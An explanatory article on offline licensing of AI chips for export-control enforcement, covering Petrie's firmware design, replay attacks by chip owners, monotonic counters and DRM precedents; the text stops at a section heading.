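# Trusted time and usage counting for offline licensing of AI chips

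## How an offline license for an AI chip works

An offline license is a signed digital message that permits one computer chip to run for a limited time or to do a limited amount of work. The chip checks the message without a network connection. When the permitted amount runs out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new license. Researchers in AI governance proposed the idea for AI chips, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and it remains a proposal as of December 2026.

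The authorizer is the body that signs licenses, which could be a regulator, a chipmaker or several parties jointly. The allowance is the time or work that a chip may still use before it needs another license. The usage meter is the circuit or code that measures work done and subtracts it from the allowance. These parts are ordinary, but offline licensing is hard because the person whose use the chip limits also has possession of it. That person can unplug the chip, disconnect it or tamper with it, and it must still correctly track how much time has passed or how much work it has done, and which licenses it has already accepted.

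An offline license is a file that the chip reads. It is different from an export license, an older term in this field for a government's permission to ship a chip abroad. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. A government could still link them, for instance by allowing offline licenses only for chips that remain with the buyer named on the export license.

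### Why the permission runs out

Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, has restricted access to advanced AI chips, but smugglers have moved chips past those controls. A government that learns of a diverted shipment might want to switch the chips off by sending them a command over the network. A smuggler can block that command by keeping the chips behind a firewall or off the internet.

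Some lawful data center owners also disconnect their computers from outside networks for security, which is called air-gapping. O'Gara and colleagues list air-gapping as an open problem for schemes that locate chips by exchanging messages with them over the internet.

A chip that receives no new license stops working once its allowance runs out, so the authorizer can stop it without finding or contacting it, by no longer signing licenses for it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) relies on this to let regulators withdraw the use of a smuggled batch of chips or, in an emergency, many chips at once.

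An authorizer can withdraw permission only slowly, because the chip keeps running until it has used up its current allowance and any unused licenses its owner has stored. A late, offline or hostile authorizer affects the owner in the same way as one that has decided to refuse a license, which is part of why chipmakers and governments argue over "kill switches".

"Offline" means that the chip needs no live connection. The owner and authorizer still communicate, but a person can carry the files to and from the chip. In Petrie's scheme, the owner of air-gapped chips collects their identification numbers and sends them to the regulator, in the simplest case by email or through a web portal. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If it approves, it signs licenses, and the owner loads them. Petrie expects owners to prefer this occasional paperwork,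 most of which software could handle, to a system that gives a regulator remote access to their machines.

### The proposals of January 2024

Two reports from American research organizations set out the idea in the same month. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) calls the licenses "operating licenses". Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, current software and, where the rules require one, a current license specific to that chip. If the check fails, the module would block the chip. The license is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much like the product key that unlocks a commercial program.

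CNAS did not think existing security hardware was ready for offline licensing, because manufacturers do not usually design it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the device. It therefore suggested introducing licenses in stages, starting with a software update for chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would be tamper-evident, meaning that attempts to open or alter them leave a permanent trace, and eventually tamper-proof. CNAS estimated that the leading firms would need 18 months to four years to reach adequate hardware security.

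Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation wrote the other report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. As O'Gara and colleagues summarize it, a licensing mechanism has three core components: licenses, meters and throttling actions. The license specifies an amount, the meter counts towards it, and the throttling action is what happens to a chip without a valid license. A designer could stop the chip completely, restrict a single capability, such as moving data to and from memory, or slow the whole chip down.

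These proposals require different things of the chip. If the issuer renews a key periodically, the chip has to know the date, or at least how long ago it accepted the last key. A license for an amount of work requires only a count. The proposals overlap, because RAND's list of things to meter includes ordinary clock time as well as energy, arithmetic operations and data transfers.

Commercial licenses for hardware functions already exist. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain features of a chip. It is a precedent for the licensing mechanism, but it provides little evidence of how well the mechanism would resist an owner with a strategic reason to defeat it, because an Intel customer who cheats gains only features that were already for sale.

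### Petrie's design, step by step

James Petrie's 2024 paper turned the outline into a specific procedure. He aimed for the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver quickly, ideally as an update to chips already sold, and described it as a best guess, not an authoritative specification. The procedure relies on four ordinary computer security components.

Firmware is low-level software, stored with a chip, that starts and controls the chip. Petrie's design puts the licensing rules in the firmware, so the chip needs no new circuits.

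Secure boot checks firmware when the chip starts up and lets it run only if the manufacturer has signed it. CNAS (December 2024) gives the example of the Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that ensures the device uses only legitimate firmware and operating systems. Without such a check, an owner could replace the firmware with a version that has no licensing rules. Petrie's design also needs a firmware ratchet, a stored minimum version number that can only increase. Otherwise, an owner could install the manufacturer's older firmware, which is signed but has no licensing rules.

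Nonvolatile memory keeps its contents without power. The chip uses it to store unused licenses and to record which ones it has already used.

A digital signature lets the chip tell the authorizer's messages from forgeries. The authorizer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the exact contents of a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. If someone changes a single digit of the message, the signature no longer fits, and they can't practically compute a new one without the private key. Petrie places the authorizer's public key inside the firmware, so if an owner swapped it for another key, secure boot would reject the altered firmware.

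A license in this design is a small file with three fields: the device ID of the chip it is for, the license's ID, and the number of clock cycles it permits. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. The authorizer signs the three fields together, so nobody can reuse a license's signature with a larger number of cycles.

Once secure boot has finished, the chip goes through the following steps.

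1. It looks in its nonvolatile memory for a license. The memory should ideally hold several, so that the end of one does not interrupt the owner's work.
2. It tests the license in four ways.
   - The device ID in the license must match the chip's own.
   - The license ID must be larger than the largest one the chip has used before.
   - The number of cycles must be reasonable, for example not negative.
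   - The signature must fit the message and must come from the private key that matches the authorizer's public key.
3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for more licenses and performs no computation until it gets a valid one.
4. If a license passes, the chip first records its ID as used, and then adds the permitted cycles to the allowance.
5. While it works, the chip subtracts cycles from the allowance as they go by. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

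Because the chip compares each license ID with the largest one so far, it has to store only that one number. However, an owner who loads license 8 before license 7 can no longer use license 7. The test for a reasonable number of cycles mainly protects against mistakes by the authorizer, since an owner cannot alter a signed number. This test is useful because software can easily misread a negative number as an enormous positive one.

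The order of the two actions in step 4 also favors the authorizer. The chip marks the license as used before it credits the cycles, so if the power fails in between, the owner loses a license. In the opposite order, the owner would have the cycles and the chip would have no record that the license was used, although in this design the power failure would also erase the cycles.

Petrie's example license permits 10^15 cycles. A license for *N* cycles lasts *N*/*f* seconds on a chip that runs at *f* cycles per second. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second (1.7 gigahertz), the example license lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. A chip that runs continuously for a year would need about 54 such licenses. Since each license names a single chip, the owner of 10,000 chips would need more than half a million license files a year. Software can easily handle that many files, but someone has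 to keep signing licenses at that scale. Petrie leaves the number of licenses per chip to the authorizer, who has to weigh the burden on owners against the ability to stop chips in an emergency.

The figure of 6.8 days holds only for that clock speed. At 1.2 gigahertz, the same license lasts about 9.6 days. A chip uses up none of its license while it is powered off, because no cycles pass. The license has no date on it, so an unused one signed in January will still work in December, provided that the chip has not used a higher ID in the meantime. Owners can therefore stockpile licenses in case the authorizer stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes making new licenses conditional on attestation, a signed report by the chip about its own state, which would show that it has used the old ones.

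Switching the chip off also erases its remaining allowance, though not its record of used license IDs. If a chip with the 6.8-day license shuts down after two days, it has used about 2.9 × 10^14 cycles and loses the other 7.1 × 10^14, worth 4.8 days. On restart, it rejects the old license because that ID is already on record, and it needs the next one. Petrie accepts this waste because keeping the remainder would require the chip to write a changing number to nonvolatile memory that nobody outside the chip can alter, and he did not want to assume that existing chips have such memory to spare.

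Petrie infers that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, has all the features he ranks as highly important, because its product brief mentions secure boot with code authentication and rollback protection. The inference is fair, but it is based on a couple of sentences in a sales document and not on an examination of the chip. He also notes that the amount of free secure memory is unknown. On this basis he estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version, and deployment within a year. Hardware built for the purpose would follow in two to four years and could use the same licenses, so the authorizer's side of the system would not have to change.

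### The owner as attacker

In offline licensing, the users themselves could be the attackers, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. Most chip security instead protects a device's owner against outsiders who want to read secrets or take control. An offline license must withstand an owner who has physical possession of the chip, has unlimited time with it, and wants to run thousands of them without permission. This owner also controls the power supply, the network cable and everything else in the room. The scheme can work only if the owner doesn't have the authorizer's or the manufacturer's private key.

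The number of chips matters as much as physical access to them. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier developers typically train on many advanced chips, and gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example. One unlocked chip is of little use for that. If a specialist needs a full day to alter each chip by hand, a cluster of that size would take 100,000 working days, and some of the chips would be destroyed. Petrie is therefore more concerned about attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips than about those that need delicate work or expensive equipment.

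That ranking is sensible, but some attacks are very hard to find and almost effortless to repeat. A firmware flaw is present in every chip that runs that firmware, so the effort needed to break the first chip is a poor guide to the effort needed to break the ten-thousandth. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents the firmware approach as a near-term solution but acknowledges that sophisticated physical attacks could target its single points of failure. For future chips, the paper instead proposes thousands of small built-in security blocks, each of which would check for current authorization individually.

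How hard owners will try to defeat a chip's defenses varies, and CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend a great deal and do not care about getting caught. Inspections help in the first two settings, and tamper-evident chips are useful there because inspectors can find traces of tampering. An owner in a country that refuses inspectors is in the third setting, and the chip has only its own defenses against that owner.

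### What the chip has to know

Behind the control flow are four questions that the chip must answer before and while it works.

A valid signature shows that the license is genuine, provided that the authorizer's private key stays secret and the owner cannot replace the public key on the chip. Petrie suggests that a license might need signatures from all of several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge it.

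The device ID shows whether a license is for a particular chip, provided that the owner cannot change the ID. If the owner could give a thousand chips the same ID, one license would work on all of them.

The chip can't tell from the license alone whether it is new. A license that the chip used last month still has a valid signature and is still made out to that chip. The chip therefore has to compare the license with a record of its own past. If the owner can erase that record or restore an earlier version of it, he can get the chip to accept the old license again, which security engineers call replay.

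To enforce a license's limit on use, the chip needs a meter that counts all of its work, a stored count that only the meter can change, and a shutoff that the owner cannot disable. If the license is time-limited, the chip also needs a clock that the owner cannot set.

The public key and the device ID can stay the same for the chip's whole life. A manufacturer can set them in the factory and make them very hard to alter, and phones and computers already depend on such fixed values. But the record of used licenses and the remaining allowance must change constantly while the chip is in the owner's possession, and they may change only in one direction. Memory that works this way is scarcer than memory that never changes, and the need for it causes most of the difficulty in offline licensing.

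### Where things stand in December 2026

No AI chip on sale appears to need an operating license. Nvidia, the leading maker, stated in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors (Taipei Times, 2025). Under its newest safeguard, announced on 30 November 2026, Nvidia will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It gives auditors information, but Nvidia does not describe any way for it to stop a chip.

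The US Congress has moved in the same direction with the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to help locate chips. An August 2025 version, published as a proposed amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025), would have required exported chips to carry a mechanism "that permits location verification". The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip.

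None of this would disable a chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill postpones more invasive enforcement, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study and a review. The government could learn from an audit that a thousand chips were missing, but those chips would keep working.

The Act is now close to becoming law. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defense bill. Her account of the negotiations relies on anonymous sources. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

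Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae's account of the interview, the new bill would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before it connects. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) shows that they were talking about tracking. The remark is therefore not evidence that Nvidia could build a license check that its own customers couldn't defeat.

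*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foster's party will hold majorities in both chambers from January. That should at least make it easier for his bill to get a hearing. His outline leaves open whether the licenses would expire, whether they would limit time or the amount of computation, and whether a chip could check one without a network connection.

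## Why a signed license can be used twice

A license's signature stays valid after use, so only the chip's record of past licenses can stop the owner from loading it again. That record is in memory in the owner's building, and an owner who can restore the memory to its earlier contents can reuse the license.

### The replay argument

The argument applies to any device for which four premises hold, whatever its design.

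1. What the device does next depends only on its fixed parts (its circuits, firmware and permanent keys), on the content of its changeable memory, and on the inputs it receives.
2. The owner can restore all of the changeable memory to an earlier content.
3. The owner can supply again every message that the device received the first time.
4. Either the device reads no clock, or the owner can make the clock show the same time again.

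A chip that is returned to an earlier memory state and given the same inputs will do what it did before. Let *F*(*s*, *x*) be the chip's decision and new memory content, given memory content *s* and inputs *x*. Suppose the chip had memory *s*₀ when it first received license *L*, and accepted it. If the owner restores *s*₀ and presents *L* again, the chip computes *F*(*s*₀, *L*) again and accepts the license again. The owner can repeat this as often as he likes.

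The argument assumes that the owner can restore all of the chip's memory. If even one number keeps its newer value, the chip is not back in its old state, and the firmware can compare that number with the rest. A second copy of the record does not help if the owner can restore that copy too.

Random numbers generated by the chip help prevent reuse only if the license has to match them. Otherwise, the chip runs the same checks on the license file and accepts it whatever number it drew.

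In Petrie's design, an owner who restores the largest used license ID from 8 to 7 can load license 8 again and gain another 10^15 cycles. By repeating this, the owner could run the chip all year on one license instead of about 54. Petrie acknowledges the problem and notes that standard flash memory, the common kind of nonvolatile memory, is usually easy for outsiders to write to.

### A license for three runs

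Suppose a license permits three runs. The chip records each run in a flash memory log before starting it, and signs the log with a secret key that never leaves the chip. An owner could copy the memory just after loading the license, then restore that copy after the third run. The old log's signature is still valid, so if the chip has no other record of the runs, it will accept the log and allow three more.

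| Event | Honest log | Restored log |
|---|---|---|
| Owner loads the license | 3 runs left | 3 runs left (owner keeps a copy) |
| First run | 2 left | 2 left |
| Second run | 1 left | 1 left |
| Third run | 0 left | 0 left |
| Before the fourth request | 0 left | 3 left (owner puts the copy back) |
| Chip checks the signature on the log | Valid | Valid |
| Fourth request | Chip refuses | Chip runs |

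An owner with a license for three runs can get up to 3(*k* + 1) runs by restoring an old copy of the log *k* times. This requires no forgery, because the chip itself wrote and signed every line of the restored log, and the log was accurate when it was written.

The log lacks freshness, the assurance that a stored record is the most recent one. The term is common in research on digital rights management (DRM), the technology publishers use to restrict what customers can do with music, films and software. *Play it once again, Sam* (Sadeghi, Scheibel and colleagues, 2006) lists freshness as a security objective separate from the integrity of the license and protection against forgery.

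### Why encryption, signatures and hash chains fail

Encrypting the log stops the owner from reading it, but he can still save a copy of the encrypted data and restore it later. *How to Build a Trusted Database System on Untrusted Storage* (Maheshwari, Vingralek and Shapiro, 2000) gives the example of a consumer whose account database is stored on his own computer. He saves a copy of the database, buys some goods and then restores the copy, which erases the record of the payments.

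Signing the log stops the owner from changing "0 left" to "3 left" by hand. But an old copy with "3 left" still passes the signature check if the owner restores it, because the chip signed that copy and the chip's key has not changed since.

A hash chain lets the chip detect an entry deleted from the middle of a log, but not the removal of every entry after a certain point. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the owner deletes the second run and keeps the third, the third entry no longer matches the one before it, and the chip can detect the gap. But if the owner restores the whole log to the moment of loading, there is no gap to detect. The first entry never referred to any later ones, so the shortened chain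 is still valid.

Combining these methods does not help either. Each check depends only on the stored copy and the keys in the chip, so a copy that passed once will pass again as long as the keys stay the same. Sadeghi and colleagues extend the point to entire encrypted file systems, since an owner can restore a complete backup of one. Petrie likewise concludes that, for AI chips, signing the record of used licenses would prevent trivial changes but would not stop the owner from reloading an old version.

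Changing the key would work if the owner could not restore the old one. Sadeghi and colleagues considered having a computer's security chip create a new master key before every shutdown to make older copies of the data unreadable. On chips of the time, replacing that key required first clearing the chip's ownership, which switched the chip off.

### Three ways out

A designer can prevent replay by making any one of three things impossible for the owner: restoring all of the memory, supplying every message again, or repeating the time.

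The protected memory can be very small. Maheshwari and colleagues needed only 16 bytes for a database of any practical size. Their system hashes each piece of data, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single top hash depends on all the data. Only the top hash has to be in memory that the owner cannot write to. If the owner restores an old database, its top hash no longer matches the protected one, and the program rejects the data.

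The system can also use a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase. After each change, the program raises the counter and signs a certificate that contains the new count and the top hash. In the three-run example, if the counter is at 100 when the owner loads the license and rises by one with each run, it is at 103 after the third run. The chip then rejects the copy that the owner puts back, because that copy still contains 100.

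This protection takes little computing time. In preliminary tests, encryption and hashing made up 6 percent of the database's total overhead. Its assumptions are harder to meet. Maheshwari and colleagues assume a processor that runs only trusted programs, another 16 bytes of memory that only those programs can read, and a protected memory that a power failure cannot leave half updated. They also leave open what should happen once the system detects tampering, but with an offline license the chip can simply stop.

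For licenses on AI chips, Petrie suggests the same type of counter that enforces the firmware ratchet. His design already fails if the owner can lower the ratchet, so using this type of counter for licenses adds little to what the authorizer must trust anyway. Space for the counter may be scarce, though.

Petrie's alternative for chips without suitable memory uses random data to prevent the owner from reusing an old reply from the regulator. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing new random data. The owner sends the request to the regulator, who signs and returns it, and the chip then works for a set number of operations. An old reply fails because it was signed for a different request. The chip doesn't need a record of past licenses, but the owner needs a new reply after every restart.

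The chip must store the challenge, a random number, until the reply arrives. If the owner can save and restore that number, he can restore it together with the old reply, and the two will match. A chip that draws a new number at every start can prevent this by keeping the number only in its internal working memory, which loses its content without power. The random number generator must also produce a new number after the restart. If it calculates its output from a stored starting value that the owner can restore, it will produce the old challenge again.

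A trusted clock lets the authorizer put an end date on the license. If a license permits unlimited use until 31 March, loading it twice gains nothing, because it ends on that date either way. *Preventing Piracy While Preserving Privacy* (Rabin and Shasha, 2005) describes an anti-piracy scheme that relies on a clock whose progress even the device's owner cannot alter and a supervising program that the owner can neither change nor interrupt. Rabin and Shasha considered both achievable with the technology of the day, but they were aiming only for a "speed bump" against piracy, a much lower standard than an authorizer of AI chips would need.

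An expiry date limits how much extra work an owner can get by replaying a license, but it does not enforce the license's limit on work. Suppose Petrie's license for 10^15 cycles also expired after 30 days. A chip at 1.7 gigahertz completes about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles in that time, so an owner who kept restoring the memory could get up to 4.4 times the permitted work before the license expired. A shorter license period would lower that maximum.

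Trusted time also partly depends on the other two solutions. A clock inside the chip stores its reading in changeable memory, so an owner who can restore an earlier reading can set the clock back. If the time comes from outside in a signed message, the owner can record the message and replay it later, unless the chip requires each message to answer a fresh challenge.

### Blank memory and old memory

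An owner may be able to erase a chip's memory without being able to choose its new content. For example, cutting the power empties the chip's working memory. A designer can ensure that once a chip is in service, its record is never blank in normal operation. The firmware can then treat a blank record as a sign of tampering or failure and refuse to run until the authorizer has dealt with it.

If the stored license ID is 7, the chip may never have received license 8, or its owner may have restored the earlier valid record after license 8 replaced it. The memory is identical in both cases, so inspecting it cannot distinguish them.

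Whether a reset to zero is safe depends on what the number means. In Petrie's design, an allowance of zero stops the chip, so an owner who erases the allowance only loses cycles. But if the largest used license ID fell to zero, every license ever issued for that chip would have a larger ID and would pass the test. The firmware must therefore never read blank memory as "no licenses used yet". One solution is for the factory to write a signed starting record into each chip, and for the firmware to reject any chip that has none. This protects against an owner who can erase the memory but not write to it. An owner who can also write to it can put back the factory record, which is a valid earlier value.

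Maheshwari and colleagues describe an IBM security processor that clears its battery-backed memory when it detects tampering. If that memory held the decryption key, the owner can no longer decrypt any copies of the data he has saved.

A later DRM design, described in *Enabling Fairer Digital Rights Management with Trusted Computing* (Sadeghi, Wolf and colleagues, 2007), has the same property. A user who reinstalls the whole system to erase the usage records also deletes the keys that open the licensed content, which makes the licenses unusable. This protects the publisher, but a user whose disk has really failed loses the use of their licenses too.

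Backups would help that user, but they are also earlier valid records. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that an attacker might fake a disk failure to restore one. They recommend making frequent backups and banning the restoration of old ones. This limits how far back an attacker can go but does not prevent the attack. An authorizer of offline licenses would face the same problem whenever an owner reported that a chip had lost its record. It could authorize a fresh start only in reply to a challenge from the chip, or require the owner to return the chip.

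### What DRM researchers built

A year later, two of the three database authors, Shapiro and Vingralek, returned to the problem in *How to Manage Persistent State in DRM Systems* (2001), which considers devices completely under the user's control. According to Sadeghi and colleagues' summary, they proposed keeping the changing records with an outside "locker" service. Without such a service, they assumed that the device has a little memory that an attacker can neither read nor write, and counters that move in only one direction. They expected manufacturers to build these from battery-backed memory or special functions on the chip.

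A locker service keeps the record out of the owner's control, but the device has to reach the service whenever it needs the record. Sadeghi and colleagues rejected remote storage for that reason, and also noted that an attack on the service could block everyone's licenses at once. The remaining options for an offline license are the protected memory and the counter.

A 2006 paper describes stateful licenses, which permit use for *n* days or *n* times. Ordinary backup software can reset such a license on a PC. According to the paper, publishers therefore tended to offer licenses whose state never changes, or to sell closed systems. The paper's design uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that many manufacturers put on a computer's main board. The licenses and an index are encrypted and stored on the ordinary hard disk. The index holds a hash of the latest version of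 each license and a count that should always equal a monotonic counter in the TPM.

Using a license takes the following steps.

1. When the computer starts, the TPM releases the storage key only if the expected software is running.
2. The storage software decrypts the index and compares its count with the TPM's counter. If the two differ, the index is out of date.
3. When the user asks to play a song, the licensing software loads the license, checks its conditions and reduces the number of uses left.
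4. The storage software saves the changed license and an index with a count one higher, and then raises the TPM's counter to match.
5. The licensing software plays the song.

As in Petrie's procedure, the device records the use before it grants the benefit. If the power fails during step 4, after the storage software has saved the index but before the counter rises, the two numbers will differ even though nobody has cheated. The paper leaves the response to a mismatch to the platform's security policy, so whoever writes that policy has to decide how to treat mismatches caused by power cuts.

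Sadeghi and colleagues also show that memory that survives a loss of power is not enough if the computer's owner can write to it. An older version of the TPM, 1.1b, had a register of this kind, and an earlier project had used it to check for freshness. But the owner held the password for writing to the register and could save its value and restore it later. Version 1.2 offered memory with restricted write access and at least four monotonic counters, so the design requires that version.

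The 2007 paper extends the design to licenses that arrive offline, for example on a DVD. The recipient's device must then accept each license only once, and the paper offers several ways to ensure this. The device can keep a list of every license it has ever received, including expired ones, but the list may grow very long. It can send the publisher a nonce, a number used only once, and delete it after the license comes back with the same number. It can also create a separate key for each license and delete the key when the license expires.

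All of these methods depend on the counter because it protects the storage that holds the list, the nonces and the keys. Without that protection, the owner could restore a deleted nonce or key as easily as a used license. The device has to store the nonce because a license on a DVD may take days to arrive, and the device may be shut down in the meantime.

The schemes in both papers also let users lend licenses. If one user lends a song to another for a week, the lender's copy must stay disabled for that week and the borrower's must then stop working. A counter cannot enforce this, because it can show that a record is the latest one but not how many days have passed since the device wrote it. The 2007 paper assumes that secure time is available.

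Both designs also depend on a lot of software working correctly. In the 2007 version, the storage and licensing software and the programs that play the content are all part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. The design keeps this base small by putting the ordinary operating system in a separate compartment. Its designers estimate that around 50,000 lines of code run with full privileges, compared with about 40 million lines for Windows XP as a whole. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) aims to reduce the amount of trusted software further with a scheme that works without a trusted operating system. It too treats a trusted monotonic counter as the defense that offline applications need against replay.

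Sadeghi and colleagues built a working prototype, but the timings in their 2006 paper are weak evidence for its replay protection. They timed the setup of a secure connection to a licensed device, using version 1.1b chips, which the same paper rules out for storing stateful licenses.

The hardware assumption is the hardest to apply to AI chips. The 2007 paper assumes that the TPM will show signs of tampering but give only limited protection against physical attacks, because stronger protection would cost more. A music publisher might accept that, since few customers would attack a circuit board to get free songs. The owner of thousands of smuggled AI chips has far more to gain. If he finds a cheap way to lower or replace the counter, every old record that matches the lower count becomes valid again.

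## Counters and memory that cannot be rewound

Whether an owner can lower or replace a monotonic counter depends on how the manufacturer built it and where it sits in the machine. In a 2006 paper, Sarmenta and colleagues describe a monotonic counter as a stored value with two commands. "Read" returns the value, and "Increment" raises it and returns the new value. The value must survive a loss of power, no series of commands may bring back an earlier value, and commands that arrive together must take effect one at a time.

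Because a possible attacker holds the counter, it must also resist tampering or at least reveal it, and its answers must be provably new. Whoever reads the counter sends a nonce, and the counter returns its value and the nonce, signed with a secret key that never leaves the counter.

### Fuses and antifuses

A fuse is a tiny conducting link on a chip that a pulse of current can break. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a pulse makes it conduct. In both cases, one bit changes permanently from 0 to 1.

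A burned fuse cannot be restored, so fuses cannot store a rising count as an ordinary binary number. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would require two bits to change from 1 back to 0. Instead, the chip burns one fuse for each increment, and the count is the number of burned fuses. *Design and Analysis of Trusted Computing Platforms* (Schellekens, 2012) gives an example from the standard for security modules in mobile phones, which includes a five-bit counter for checking start-up firmware. The counter runs from 0 to 31, so a manufacturer can build it from 31 fuses. The Xbox 360 game console and Motorola's Droid X phone also used fuses to stop owners from installing older software.

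Fuses sit on the same silicon as the processor, so there is no exposed wire between the two. But every increment permanently uses up a bit. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider fuses practical only for counts that rise rarely and stay low, such as the number of licenses a chip has activated.

Processors often have no rewritable nonvolatile memory on the same chip. Flash memory needs manufacturing steps beyond those for ordinary logic circuits, and Schellekens says the added cost is why phone processors and PC chipsets lacked it. Nonvolatile memory that could be made with the ordinary logic process existed in 2012 but was not yet widely used. Strackx (2014), in *Security Primitives for Protected-Module Architectures*, also found that cost kept nonvolatile memory out of processors.

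### Counters on a separate chip

A designer can put the counter on a second chip made by a process that allows rewritable memory. The TPM is the common example. In TPM 1.2, the computer can increment only one of the chip's counters between restarts.

Sarmenta and colleagues measured a Broadcom TPM in an HP desktop computer. An increment took about 0.4 seconds, and signing the result took another second. The chip allowed only one increment every 2.1 seconds. The TPM standard lets manufacturers limit the counter to one increment every five seconds to keep its memory from wearing out. At that rate, a 32-bit counter would take about 680 years to run through its 4.3 billion values, so the practical limits are speed and memory wear rather than range.

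Two seconds between increments is short enough if the counter rises once per license, but far too long for counting the work itself, because a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz completes about 3.6 billion cycles between increments.

If the counter is on a separate chip, the owner can also reach the wire that connects it to the processor. Schellekens and his colleagues recorded the traffic between a TPM and its computer with standard laboratory equipment, and he calls the connection "literally and figuratively the weakest link". The design had wrongly assumed that nobody could listen or interfere between the two chips. A designer can put the counter and the processor on one piece of silicon, or have the counter sign its value together with the processor's nonce.

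The signature does not help if the processor accepts readings from any genuine counter chip, since the owner could install a new one whose count is still zero. The processor therefore needs a permanent record of which counter chip belongs to it. O'Gara and colleagues call this component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in new combinations.

Replay-protected flash applies a similar idea to a whole block of memory. Phones commonly have a small area of it in their storage chip. The processor and the storage chip share a secret key, and the storage chip keeps a count of writes. It accepts a write only with a code computed from the key and the current count, so a recorded write fails if it is replayed. For reads, the processor sends a nonce so that it can detect a replayed response. This memory can hold the allowance itself, not just a count, but it wears out like other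 flash, and it gives no protection if the owner extracts the key or changes the memory cells directly.

Intel once offered monotonic counters with SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The 2017 paper on ROTE, a system that protects SGX programs against attackers who restore old data, tested these counters and found them slow and liable to wear out under frequent use. Intel later withdrew them from its SGX software for Linux, so developers had to rely on services outside the processor. ROTE replaces the local counter with a group of machines that keep track of one another's counts, so an attacker has to reset all of them. This is a weak defense for offline licensing, because the owner of an AI cluster has all the machines in the same building and can switch them off together.

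### Battery-backed memory

Battery-backed RAM keeps its contents when the main power goes off. Unlike flash, it does not wear out, and a chip can update it quickly enough to track a usage allowance exactly. Schellekens notes that makers of reprogrammable chips use it to store secret keys.

The battery is the weak part, because if it fails or the owner removes it, the record disappears and the chip has to stop. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery that lasts through shipping and storage inside the chip's protective enclosure. A larger battery outside the enclosure could supply power normally, with a small one inside to take over while the larger one is replaced. An authorizer would still need a plan for a bad batch of batteries, which could stop thousands of lawful chips within a few weeks.

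| Type | Location | Number of increments | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses or antifuses | Same silicon as the processor | One per spare bit | Fast enough for one write per license | The bits run out |
| TPM 1.2 counter | Usually a separate chip | About 4.3 billion values, but wear comes first | One every 2.1 seconds as measured; the standard allows a limit of one every 5 seconds | The connection to the processor |
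| Replay-protected flash | Storage chip | Limited by wear | Slow compared with working memory | A stolen shared key |
| Battery-backed memory | Either | No practical limit | As fast as working memory | Loss of the battery |

### A retry limit in ordinary flash

A limit on passcode guesses resembles a license for a fixed number of runs. The iPhone 5c limited how many wrong passcodes a person could enter, but it kept the count in a flash memory chip outside the main processor. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, showed that someone who restored that memory to an earlier state could keep guessing. The passcode check and the encryption still worked, but the limit depended on the stored count being the latest one.

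The iPhone 5c stored its count of failed passcode guesses in ordinary flash memory, so an attacker could reset the count by restoring an earlier copy of the memory. Apple later moved the count into protected counters in dedicated security hardware. An AI chip that records used licenses in ordinary external flash would have the same weakness as the iPhone 5c, however good its signatures are.

Apple's solution only partly works for license counters. A phone resets its count to zero when someone enters the right passcode, so the counter needs only a few values and never runs out. A license counter, however, has to keep rising for as long as the chip is in service, so if it is made of fuses, the designer has to include enough for every increment.

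### One counter for many records

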